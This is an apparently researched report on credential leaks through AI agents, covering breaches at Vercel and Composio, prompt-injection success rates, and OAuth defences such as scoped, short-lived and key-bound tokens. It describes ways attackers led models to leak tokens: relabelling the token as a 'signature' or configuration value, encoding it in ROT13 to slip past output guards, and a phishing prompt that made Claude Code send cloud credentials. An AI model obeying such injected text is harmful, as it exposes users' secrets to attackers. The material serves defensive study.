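The largest counts of leaked secrets come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them. It detected 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved code changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of public commits grew by 43%, so there were slightly fewer secrets per commit.

The count also depends on the method. According to Kenney and colleagues, GitGuardian's previous report put the 2024 figure at 23.8 million, but the chart in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) shows 21 million for that year.

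GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. The others may have expired, been placeholders, or been of kinds the company can't test. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to put API keys directly into these files.

Its figures on how long secrets keep working are more alarming. Of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. Between those two dates, fewer than one in ten of the remaining secrets expired or were disabled by their owners, although all of them were publicly visible. The 64% is not directly comparable with the 8.8%, because the older group contained only secrets already confirmed as working.

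Some of these keys probably protect nothing of value, and their owners may have forgotten them. GitGuardian says companies leave keys valid because they fear that replacing them will break their systems. Kenney and colleagues cite an independent 2019 study by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, which found that many secrets on GitHub stayed valid long after publication. None of these counts includes keys in private chats or agent logs, which outside researchers cannot scan.

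### The Vercel breach

Vercel, a web hosting company, was breached through an AI product that the company itself had not bought. At least one employee had used a work account to sign up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite, whose agents could act in users' other applications, and had granted it "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder in its cloud systems probably stole some users' OAuth tokens and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's Google mail and documents. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026.

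Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker moved into internal systems and decrypted environment variables belonging to a limited number of customers. The customers had not marked these as sensitive, but the variables could still include API keys and database passwords. The leaked connector token thus led to the theft of other stored secrets.

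Neither company mentions prompt injection, and the malware is enough to explain the theft. It did not require the agents to misbehave, because their maker held tokens with broad access.

Context.ai had detected the intrusion in March and shut down the affected systems. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Vercel warned its own customers that deleting a project would not make them safe, because the stolen secrets might still give access to their production systems. Customers had to replace the secrets before deleting the project.

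### The Composio breach

In May 2026 an attacker broke into Composio, which provides ready-made connectors to companies that build agents and stores their users' credentials. Composio (2026) lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, 12 for Gmail and about 30 for other services. Together these were roughly 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it held credentials for well over a million. The attacker probably also had access to a store containing 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to call Composio.

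Some victims were customers of Composio's customers. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the breach affected GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent users.

The role of prompt injection is less clear here than at Vercel. According to Composio, the attacker tried many exploits generated with a language model until one gave access to an internal AI tool that monitored the company's systems. The attacker used that tool to reach the software that repairs faulty connectors, registered malicious tool definitions, and then ran code where Composio runs its tools. Composio doesn't say whether the first step involved injected instructions, so the breach is not a proven case of prompt injection.

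Material's column says a stolen OAuth token was the way into both Vercel and Composio. But Composio's account says the attacker first got in through the AI tool, though it also reports that the attacker used some employees' Gmail tokens to enter other systems that let people sign in through an emailed link. For such systems, a token that can read someone's mail works much like a password.

Revoking the credentials was difficult. Composio cancelled OAuth tokens across about 100 services, but Google refused to revoke some tokens that still worked, including those for applications that a company's administrator had approved. Removing a connection from Composio did not necessarily cancel its token either. Composio also deleted all of its own API keys created before 23 May, warning customers that their live products would stop working until they installed new keys. It could not cancel most of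 the API keys that users had stored for other services, so those users had to replace the keys with each provider themselves.

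## How often models obey injected instructions, and what training and filters change

Researchers estimate how often agents obey hidden instructions by planting an instruction in something the agent has to read, running the agent, and checking whether it did what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal. The breaches at Vercel and Composio do not help to estimate how often an agent would obey a hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF.

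The same model can appear to resist injected instructions in one test and often obey them in another. VentureBeat cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. In a coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

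### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a model is to reuse a fixed list of known attacks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks from 2024, supplied such lists for agents that use tools, and developers of later defences reported their scores on AgentDojo. A fixed list lets researchers compare many models under the same conditions, but developers can study the list, and a model trained on similar attacks may learn to recognise little else.

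An adaptive attacker changes the attack after each failure, using whatever the system reveals. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should assume the same when they test language models.

Tests also differ in whether they report the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. If an attacker makes a hundred attempts on each of ten scenarios and succeeds once, the rate is 0.1% by attempts and 10% by scenarios. The second number matters more to a company that runs one agent for months, because attackers can repeatedly try what is in effect a single scenario.

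### Rahman and Kim's experiment

Rahman and Kim gave the model a dummy token that it could send to only one trusted host, and a harmless task such as summarising a web page. After reading the page, the model chose either to send data to an address or to finish with a reply. The tools recorded this choice but did not carry it out. The attacker controlled only the text of the page.

Each trial used a matched pair of pages, one clean and one poisoned. An attack counted as a success only if the model did not leak the token after reading the clean page but did after reading the poisoned one. This excluded leaks that the model would have made anyway.

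The ten plainly worded classes of attack included direct commands, text hidden in HTML, poisoned search results, false policies and encoded instructions. GPT-4o leaked the token in none of 200 trials. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, leaked it in 10% of trials, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in 19.5%. These results alone do not show that larger models resist all injected instructions.

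Rahman and Kim then wrote seven new versions of one of the ten classes, the one that steers the agent's choice of tool. Each asked for the same leak but either presented it as routine (for example, as a required field, a checksum or a configuration value) or gave the attacker's host a name resembling the trusted one. Across these seven and the original, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of trials. Two versions worked every time, and three, including the original, never did. GPT-4o mini leaked it in 62.5% of trials, but not to the same versions. The configuration-value version, which always worked on GPT-4o, never worked on GPT-4o mini.

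Rewording greatly raised the leak rate for five of the six models tested. The sixth, Mistral 7B, leaked about a quarter of the time with or without rewording.

The 40% leak rate was measured on only eight pages, all written by two researchers. It also varied between runs, with the same pages producing 64 leaks in 160 trials on one run and 51 on another.

Rahman and Kim took a template that had already worked and changed only the name of the field that the token was supposed to fill and the clause justifying it. GPT-4o sent the token in 10 of 10 trials when the page called it a signature, in 10 of 40 when the page used other neutral technical labels, and in none of 20 when the page called it a credential. The confidentiality rule had made little difference, so the attacker's own wording seems to have triggered the model's caution, and an attacker can avoid that wording.

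Inventing a new pretext was much harder than rewording an old one. Thirteen new pages, each with a different pretext, produced no leaks in 130 trials. Some of these pretexts worked once the researchers put them into the successful template, so a single working page would be valuable to other attackers.

An attacker can also try several wordings. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of the signature attack and ran each ten times. A paraphrase picked at random succeeded 52% of the time. The chance that at least one would succeed was 82% with two paraphrases and about 96% with three. Their averages and spread fit two paraphrases that always worked, one that worked six times in ten, and two that never did. If so, nine of the ten possible sets of three include a paraphrase that always worked, and the tenth succeeds 60% of the time, which gives 96%. The estimate therefore depends on five wordings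 tried on one model, and another five could give a very different answer.

All six models are old by the standards of late 2026. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 trials, but that is too few to rule out a true leak rate as high as 7.4%. The product test had no connector attached and checked for leaks only in ChatGPT's reply. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether a different model, a filter or a stricter system prompt stopped the attacks.

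### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a defence fails once in a thousand attempts on average, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, chance of succeeding at least once.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported figures close to those in this example. On Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure is well below the 9.5% that the formula gives for a single-attempt rate of 0.1%. Rounding could explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.05% would give about 5%.

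According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on an earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, and rounding cannot explain the difference.

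The formula overshoots because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If 19 of 20 scenarios are immune and one gives way on 2% of attempts, the average rate is still 0.1%. A hundred attempts at each scenario would have an 87% chance of breaking the weak one, but the average across all 20 would be only 4.3%. Repeated attempts also tend to fail for the same reason. If a model ignores an invoice because its hidden text looks suspicious, it will probably ignore the same invoice next week.

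An attacker who learns can succeed more often than the formula predicts. For p = 0.52 and three attempts, the formula gives 89%, but Rahman and Kim estimated 96% because their attacker never repeated a paraphrase. A real attacker who can see what went wrong might also use each failure to write a better version. Anthropic does not publish results for the individual scenarios behind the 5 to 6%, so it is hard to say how much of that figure comes from learning and how much from a few scenarios where the model is weak.

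The average number of successes is easier to work out, because averages add up whether or not the attempts are independent. If companies gave their agents 10,000 poisoned documents and each had a 0.1% chance of working, ten would work on average. If the attempts aren't independent, the successes may come in clusters. One wording might fail everywhere for months, and a new one might then succeed at many companies using the same model.

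### Which defences worked in the experiment

Rahman and Kim tested several defences against the reworded attacks, using GPT-4o for the confidentiality rules and Llama 3.1 8B for the other defences in the table. Because the models differ, the useful comparison is between the columns with and without each defence.

| Defence | Model | Leak rate without it | Leak rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality rule covering disclosure "in any form" | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% |
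| Rule that lists forbidden behaviours, without that phrase | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| Separate channel for untrusted text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| SecAlign training | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Destination allow-list | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Split between planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |

A developer can add the broad confidentiality rule to the prompt in a few words, but the rule relies on the model treating every future pretext as covered by those words. The longer list of forbidden behaviours, without the broad phrase, did no better than the original rule.

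SecAlign fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions that arrive in a channel reserved for untrusted data. It stopped a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the model without this training obeyed every time, so the researchers had set SecAlign up correctly. It did not stop the reworded attacks. The table is not evidence that SecAlign or a separate channel makes a model more vulnerable, because Rahman and Kim ran each condition once, and results from an identical set-up in their GPT-4o tests had varied by about 8 points between runs. They also applied SecAlign to an agent with tools, although its makers trained it for ordinary text tasks.

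A separate detector did much better than the agent. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini only to decide whether a page contained a request to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. In 80 checks across the original page and its seven reworded versions, it flagged the attack every time, and it never flagged a clean page. As the agent, the same model had leaked the token in 62.5% of trials. Part of the difference must come from the detector's prompt, which described the behaviour it had to find, so the perfect score is an upper limit.

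The researchers also tested guards that checked the agent's outgoing data. One searched for the exact token and failed when the injected page included an instruction to encode the token first. A second guard decoded the encodings the researchers had thought of and stopped all of those. It missed ROT13, a simple letter substitution it had not been built to decode, in every trial.

The last two defences in the table do not need to recognise the attack or the secret. An allow-list checks only the destination, so rewording the request or encoding the token makes no difference. Its 0% follows from the design, not from the experiment, and it also blocks any legitimate traffic to hosts that aren't on the list. In the split design, one component plans the action without seeing the page, and another summarises the page without holding the token, so no wording on the page can make the second component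 reveal the token.

The split design also kept 90% of its usefulness on clean pages, but that figure comes from only ten tasks, all easy ones whose plan did not depend on the page. Rahman and Kim give its result against the plainly worded attacks as 0 in 100 in one passage, but mention one error by the planner in 100 in another. Against the reworded attacks, it leaked the token in none of 80 trials.

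### Published defences against adaptive attackers

SecAlign's failure is typical when the attacker can adapt. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

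Their methods were fairly ordinary. In one, a language model suggested changes to an attack, and a search program tested the results on the defended system and refined the most promising ones. In another, the researchers trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but their search method raised the rate above 95% for both defences. Many attacks presented the malicious step as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task, so repeating the task did not help.

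Training on known attacks did little better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a later relative of SecAlign, but the search method succeeded 96% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded in every case against StruQ, another defence that trains the model to separate instructions from data.

The four detectors in the study read text going into or out of the model and block whatever they classify as malicious. The search method beat three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which an outsider sending a PDF normally cannot. But Nasr and colleagues also found that many of the successful injections looked like ordinary business notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate text, even if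 its scores were hidden. Invoices are especially hard to filter because they are full of genuine instructions about where to send money and which reference to quote.

MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, the instruction to make them presumably came from the document. The search method still succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% of the time with details of how it works.

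These percentages do not predict what would happen to the invoice agent. Nasr and colleagues allowed attackers a lot of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop simple attacks. The study does undermine any claim of safety that depends on a low score against a fixed list of attacks.

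### Training with an attacker in the loop

Nasr and colleagues point out that earlier work on image recognition found one kind of training that gave real robustness. During training, the developer generates new attacks against the current version of the model, rather than collecting them beforehand. OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models.

GPT-Red appears to be a strong attacker. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public competition's injection scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on. It found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them. In the *Attacker Moves Second* study a year earlier, the human participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the study's search program broke 69%. The two studies used different targets and different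 people, so the comparison is not a clean measure of progress, but developers can no longer assume that skilled human attackers are the hardest test.

OpenAI used this approach to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's resistance to indirect injections in GPT-Red tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth of what it had been. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had noted that the previous generation resisted direct attacks well but was weaker against those arriving through tools and outside content. The improvement is useful because a poisoned invoice is an indirect attack. However, OpenAI used GPT-Red to train the model as well as to test it, and an attacker using different methods might do better.

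### The newest scores on a shared test

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is the best available comparison of models from different companies. It builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, so the benchmark is not fully independent of the companies whose models it scores, although no single company controls it.

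For the newer version, participants attacked frontier models in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, used 1,130 of the resulting attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. OpenAI's card for Astra used a set of 1,810. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

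| Model | Attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,130 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | 1,130 | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,130 | 43.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
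| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

The fourfold gap between Astra and Opus 5 is not a reliable measure of their relative vulnerability, because the test sets and safeguards differed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse on the larger set than on the smaller one, which suggests that the larger set is harder. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Within each company's own results, newer models resist these attacks much better than their predecessors.

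The test still uses a fixed set of attacks, however carefully Gray Swan chose them. It also counts stolen data, deleted data, a compromised system or an unauthorised payment as a success, so neither the 2.0% nor the 8.5% is the probability that a connector's token leaks.

Older tests are no longer informative because models score at or near the maximum on them. For this reason, Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, the source of the figures for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI dropped its injection test for connectors. A company that reads only the latest system cards will therefore no longer find a separate score for the connector attacks that concern it most.

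### Adaptive tests and added filters

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03% of attempts and 23 scenarios.

Anthropic then switched on its probes, which check the result of each tool call for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The share of attempts that succeeded fell to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios fell to 4 of 40. This shows that filters can be useful even if attackers can beat them in a laboratory. With Mythos 5, however, the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, which may be chance.

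This test was only partly adaptive, because Shade had developed its attacks on the same scenarios but against earlier models. Anthropic then ran those attacks against Opus 5. An attacker who had trained on Opus 5 itself might have done better. But real attackers seldom know the exact scenario, and they risk detection if they try 200 times. In a smaller test of computer use, Shade trained directly on the test cases and succeeded on one of 14.

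Filters made the largest difference in web browsing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. That result is not enough to show that the problem is solved, because Opus 4.8 had already achieved the same result with safeguards on and extended reasoning off, and it is not considered immune.

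### Leaks that resistance to injection does not prevent

A model that ignores every hidden instruction can still disclose data by mistake. OpenAI tested Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous requests, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Astra sent data somewhere it should not have in 4.3% of the tasks, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was almost the same, at 4.5%, when Astra had a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so the rate in an ordinary office should be lower. Such mistakes may still be more common than attacks for an invoice agent that has to choose between two suppliers with similar names.

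Training also gives little protection when the malicious instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran an authorised phishing exercise and persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step was to read the file containing the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

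The attack was a direct injection, so it does not show how often Claude obeys text in a PDF. But an employee can turn an indirect injection into a direct one by copying a supplier's "processing instructions" from an invoice into the chat. Anthropic explains that its defences inside the model look for actions the user did not ask for, and in this attack the user had asked for the action. It concludes that only controls outside the model would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file where Claude could not read it.

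## Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions

A company can reduce the damage from a leaked credential by issuing credentials that permit little and expire soon. The service that receives the credential enforces these limits, so the protection does not depend on the model's judgement. Okta's test agent was late to warn about the leaked Gmail token, but the delay would have mattered much less if the token had expired after five minutes.

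Most of the technical rules come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards as numbered documents called RFCs. These rules cover applications in general, and MCP applies some of them to agents.

### Which operations, service and files a token covers

A token's scope limits what its holder can do. In the accounting system, the invoice agent needs only to read a supplier's record and create a draft bill, so its token's scope should not include approving payments or editing bank details. RFC 9700, the IETF's guide to OAuth security, recommends giving each access token only the privileges its use requires, partly to reduce the impact of a leak.

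The software that requests a token has to know which scopes to ask for. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a server list the scopes a client needs when asking the client for authorization. Model Context Protocol (2025) made the same recommendation so that clients would not request excessive permissions. But if the server's developer lists every scope the service has, a client that follows the list will request them all.

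A token's audience is the service that should accept it. Suppose the employee also connects the agent to a currency converter run by a criminal. The converter receives a token with each request, and the criminal tries that token on the accounting system. If the accounting system checks the audience, it rejects the token, because the token's audience is the converter. The check does not stop an attacker who steals a token issued for the accounting system.

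An OAuth client requests a token's audience, the service meant to accept it, through a parameter confusingly called "resource". *RFC 8707*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, defines this parameter, whose value is normally the web address of a whole service, not of a file. When one service hosts many customers, *RFC 8707* recommends including the part of the address that identifies the customer, so that a token for one company's account does not work for another's. It also favours limiting each token to one service, since if two services accept the same token, either one can use it at the other after receiving it.

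The current Model Context Protocol requires both halves of this check, so clients must send the resource parameter and servers must verify that each token was meant for them. The benefit still depends on the authorization server supporting the parameter. *RFC 9449* calls audience restriction "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments. A client that uses several services needs a separate token for each, but MCP software already runs a separate client for each server, so the extra work is probably smaller there.

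Limiting a token to one file or account is often the hardest part. Campbell and colleagues list common scopes such as "admin:org" and "channels:read", which specify a type of access but not the particular resource it applies to. The invoice agent needs access to only one purchase order, but no service could sensibly define a separate scope for each one. The IETF guide refers to a structured field called "authorization_details", which can identify particular actions and resources, but only services that support the field can enforce the limit.

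If a company's file store offers only coarse scopes, the company can still narrow an agent's access with the store's sharing settings. It can put purchase orders and contracts in one folder and give the agent an account that can open only that folder. For code hosting, the repository is a convenient boundary. The hosted agents described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* use a separate access token for each repository.

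Narrow permissions matter most for secrets stored in connected data. In Zenity's attack, ChatGPT found API keys because its connector could search the user's Drive. An agent that can open only the purchase-order folder cannot find a bank password saved elsewhere, whatever instructions the PDF contains. If the agent had wider access, a shorter-lived token for the file store would not protect that password, because the agent would read it while the token still worked.

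### Proof that the sender holds a private key

A bearer token works for anyone who copies it. Fett and colleagues describe a way to change that, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The client software creates a private key for making signatures and a matching public key for checking them. It signs its request for a token, and the authorization server links the new token to the public key.

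The software then signs a fresh proof for every call. Each proof contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token (a short fingerprint computed from it). The service checks the signature against the linked key and refuses the call if any of these details is wrong. Someone who copies the token from a chat, a log or an error report cannot sign these proofs.

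DPoP would therefore have defeated the simplest form of the theft in Rahman and Kim's experiment, where the model sent a token to an attacker's address. But the agent must not be able to read the private key. If the software stores the key in a file beside the token, a coding agent that reads the folder can send both. The IETF guide makes the same point about compromised client software, and adds that a protected key store at least stops an attacker from using the token while they have no access to the store.

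An attacker who can run code inside the client may not need to copy the key, because he can have the client sign requests for him. Fett and colleagues say DPoP does not protect against this attack. The attacker could also have the client sign proofs with future dates and take them to use later. A service can prevent this later use by requiring every proof to include a recent value that the service chose.

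DPoP also doesn't prevent confused deputy attacks. If instructions in the PDF cause the invoice agent to change a bank account number, the agent's own software signs the request, and the signature is valid. The proof doesn't even cover the request body, where the new account number would be.

The IETF recommends linking access tokens to their senders, either with DPoP or with certificates that the two computers exchange when they connect. It accepts that architecture or performance may rule this out. An ordinary API key isn't linked to its sender, so someone who steals it can use it.

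### Exchanging a broad grant for one task's token

Suppose the employee approved the invoice application months ago and let it read and change everything they can in the accounting system. The application can keep that broad permission and still use a narrow token for each task, such as processing one invoice. *RFC 8693* defines the procedure for this, called token exchange.

1. The employee asks the agent to enter the supplier's invoice. The software around the model holds the employee's broad access token, which the model never sees.
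2. The software sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token", which identifies the person it is acting for. It adds an "actor token", which identifies the invoice agent. It names the accounting system as the target and requests only the scope for creating draft bills.
3. The authorization server authenticates the software, validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. The employee's token can itself contain a list of permitted actors, in a field called "may_act".
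4. The authorization server issues a new token and reports its lifetime. If it has granted a different scope from the one requested, it must report that too.
5. The software sends the draft bill to the accounting system with the new token. The accounting system checks the audience, scope and expiry before it creates the draft.

The two tokens might compare like this:

| Property | The employee's broad token | The token for this invoice |
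|---|---|---|
| Operations | Read and change suppliers, bills and payments | Create a draft bill |
| Service | Accounting system | Accounting system |
| Account | Every company the employee works for | The company that received the invoice |
| Lifetime | 60 minutes, renewable | 5 minutes |
| Who may send it | Anyone who holds it | The holder of the linked private key |
| Who it names | The employee | The employee, with the agent as actor |

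Jones and colleagues give a similar example, in which a public-facing service exchanges a user's token for one that works at an internal service for one minute. They note that the authorization server doesn't usually issue a refresh token when it exchanges one temporary credential for another.

The authorization server's policy determines how strict the exchange is. The standard permits a narrower token but doesn't require one. It also makes authentication of the requesting software optional, and Jones and colleagues warn that without it, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

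An application can also accidentally get permissions it doesn't need. When it requests several scopes at several services in one exchange, the resulting token carries every scope at every service. If the invoice application requests "read" and "write" for both the file store and the accounting system, it gets unneeded permission to write to the file store. It can avoid this by making a separate exchange for each service.

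The software also has to set the token's permissions from the employee's request, before the model reads the PDF, so that hidden text cannot expand them. If the model chooses the permissions partway through the task, text such as "this supplier requires payment approval" may be enough to get a token with broader permissions.

### How long a stolen credential remains usable

The time an attacker has with a stolen credential is

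W = max(0, min(expiry, revocation) − first misuse).

W is the usable window, the time from first misuse, when the attacker begins to use the credential, until the service stops accepting it because of expiry or revocation, whichever comes first. If the service has already stopped accepting the credential by first misuse, W is zero.

In an illustrative case, the employee starts the invoice task at minute 0 and the attacker first uses the stolen credential at minute 22.

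| Credential | Stops working at | Usable window |
|---|---|---|
| API key that the company revokes after 30 days | Minute 43,200 | 43,178 minutes, or almost 720 hours |
| 60-minute token issued at minute 0 | Minute 60 | 38 minutes |
| 5-minute token issued at minute 18 | Minute 23 | 1 minute |

A five-minute token issued at minute 10 would have expired seven minutes before the attacker tried it. The time of issue therefore matters as well as the token's lifetime. Software that requests each token just before the call that needs it leaves a thief fewer tokens to find than software that collects them all at the start.

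Short lifetimes work well against slow attackers. In Zenity's attack, the keys landed in a server log that the attacker had to read. If he checked it the next morning, a short-lived token stolen the previous afternoon would have expired. Short lifetimes work much less well against an attacker whose script watches the log and uses each token immediately. At ten requests per second, also an illustrative figure, the script could make 600 requests in a minute. That may be enough to copy the whole supplier list if the token permits it.

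The formula measures time, but harm can continue after the token expires. An attacker with a few seconds might create a new API key, add a user or share a folder with himself, and all of these would remain. The OneDrive links in the Copilot Cowork attack can also outlast the original token. A short-lived token therefore shouldn't permit any operation that creates longer-lived access.

W doesn't apply to cases such as Superhuman's, where the agent misused its access and no credential leaked. Only narrower permissions or a check on the action would have helped.

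### Refresh tokens and agents that can renew their own access

An access token that expires after five minutes gives little protection if the attacker also has the refresh token that produces new ones. The attacker can keep getting new access tokens until the refresh token itself stops working. The code that an attacker inserted at Klue collected both kinds of token.

The refresh token may also permit more than the access token issued with it. Campbell and colleagues describe a user who grants an application access to a calendar and contacts. The application requests an access token for the calendar alone, but the refresh token it receives covers both, and the application later uses it to obtain an access token for the contacts. A thief who stole the refresh token could do the same. The IETF guide calls refresh tokens an attractive target for this reason and says that authorization servers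 must decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to issue them to a given client.

OAuth already requires that a refresh token issued to a client with its own credentials, such as a company's server, be usable only by that client, so a thief needs the client's credentials as well as the token. This helps when only the token leaks, but not when an intruder controls the server that holds both.

An application on a user's own computer often can't keep such credentials secret. For these applications, the guide requires refresh tokens to be either tied to a private key or rotated. With rotation, every renewal returns a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If the thief and the real application both try to renew, one of them will present a cancelled token. The authorization server can't determine which one is the thief, so it cancels the current token as well, and the user has to approve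 access again.

Rotation can fail to detect a theft. If the employee stops using the invoice agent after the attacker takes its current refresh token, the real application never presents the old token, so the server has no reuse to detect. The guide also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but the attacker's renewals count as use and prevent this expiry.

An agent that can request new tokens itself creates the same problem even if no refresh token leaks. Suppose a coding agent can run a command at any time to get a new five-minute token. An attacker who controls the agent's instructions can have it run the command every five minutes and send him each token, so he always has a valid one. Expiry protects the company only if software outside the agent decides when to renew tokens and stops renewing them when the task ends.

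A five-minute token expires before a research agent can finish a half-hour task, so someone must write code that renews it safely. I expect issuing a new token for each call to be better in most cases than giving the agent a longer-lived one, because no token then has to last for the whole task.

### Revocation and rotation in practice

Short-lived credentials expire even if nobody notices the theft and revokes them. Anthropic points out that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Even when a company detects an intrusion, it may not know at first which tokens are affected, as happened at Context.ai.

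The time of revocation in the formula is when the service starts refusing the credential, which can be later than when an administrator cancels it. Some access tokens contain their own scope and expiry date, signed by the authorization server. A service can check such a token quickly, without contacting that server, but it won't detect a cancellation unless it also queries the server or receives a notice.

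Token exchange adds another gap, because cancelling the employee's broad token doesn't necessarily cancel the narrow tokens made from it. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange doesn't create a tight link between the old token and the new one. A five-minute token can keep working for at most five minutes after the broad one is cancelled. If the new token lasted a day, the company would have to find and cancel it separately.

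The IETF guide allows an authorization server to revoke refresh tokens automatically after a password change or logout, but does not require it. Users should therefore also remove the application's access themselves, though the Composio breach showed that even this can fail.

If an API key cannot be set to expire, rotating it regularly is a weak substitute. If a company replaces a key every 30 days and theft is equally likely at any point in the cycle, an undetected thief can use the key for 15 days on average. Rotation also fails if the thief can still read the place where the company stores the replacement, for example through malware that remains on an employee's laptop.

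Kenney and colleagues advise companies to practise the whole procedure, including expiry, revocation, disabling a connector and replacing credentials after an incident. This is good advice because a company that replaces its accounting key every month will know which programs depend on it before it has to replace the key in a hurry.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key that looks real but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The company plants it where a thief would look, such as a spreadsheet in the shared drive, and sets the service to raise an alarm when anyone tries to use it. The decoy grants no access, so losing it does no damage.

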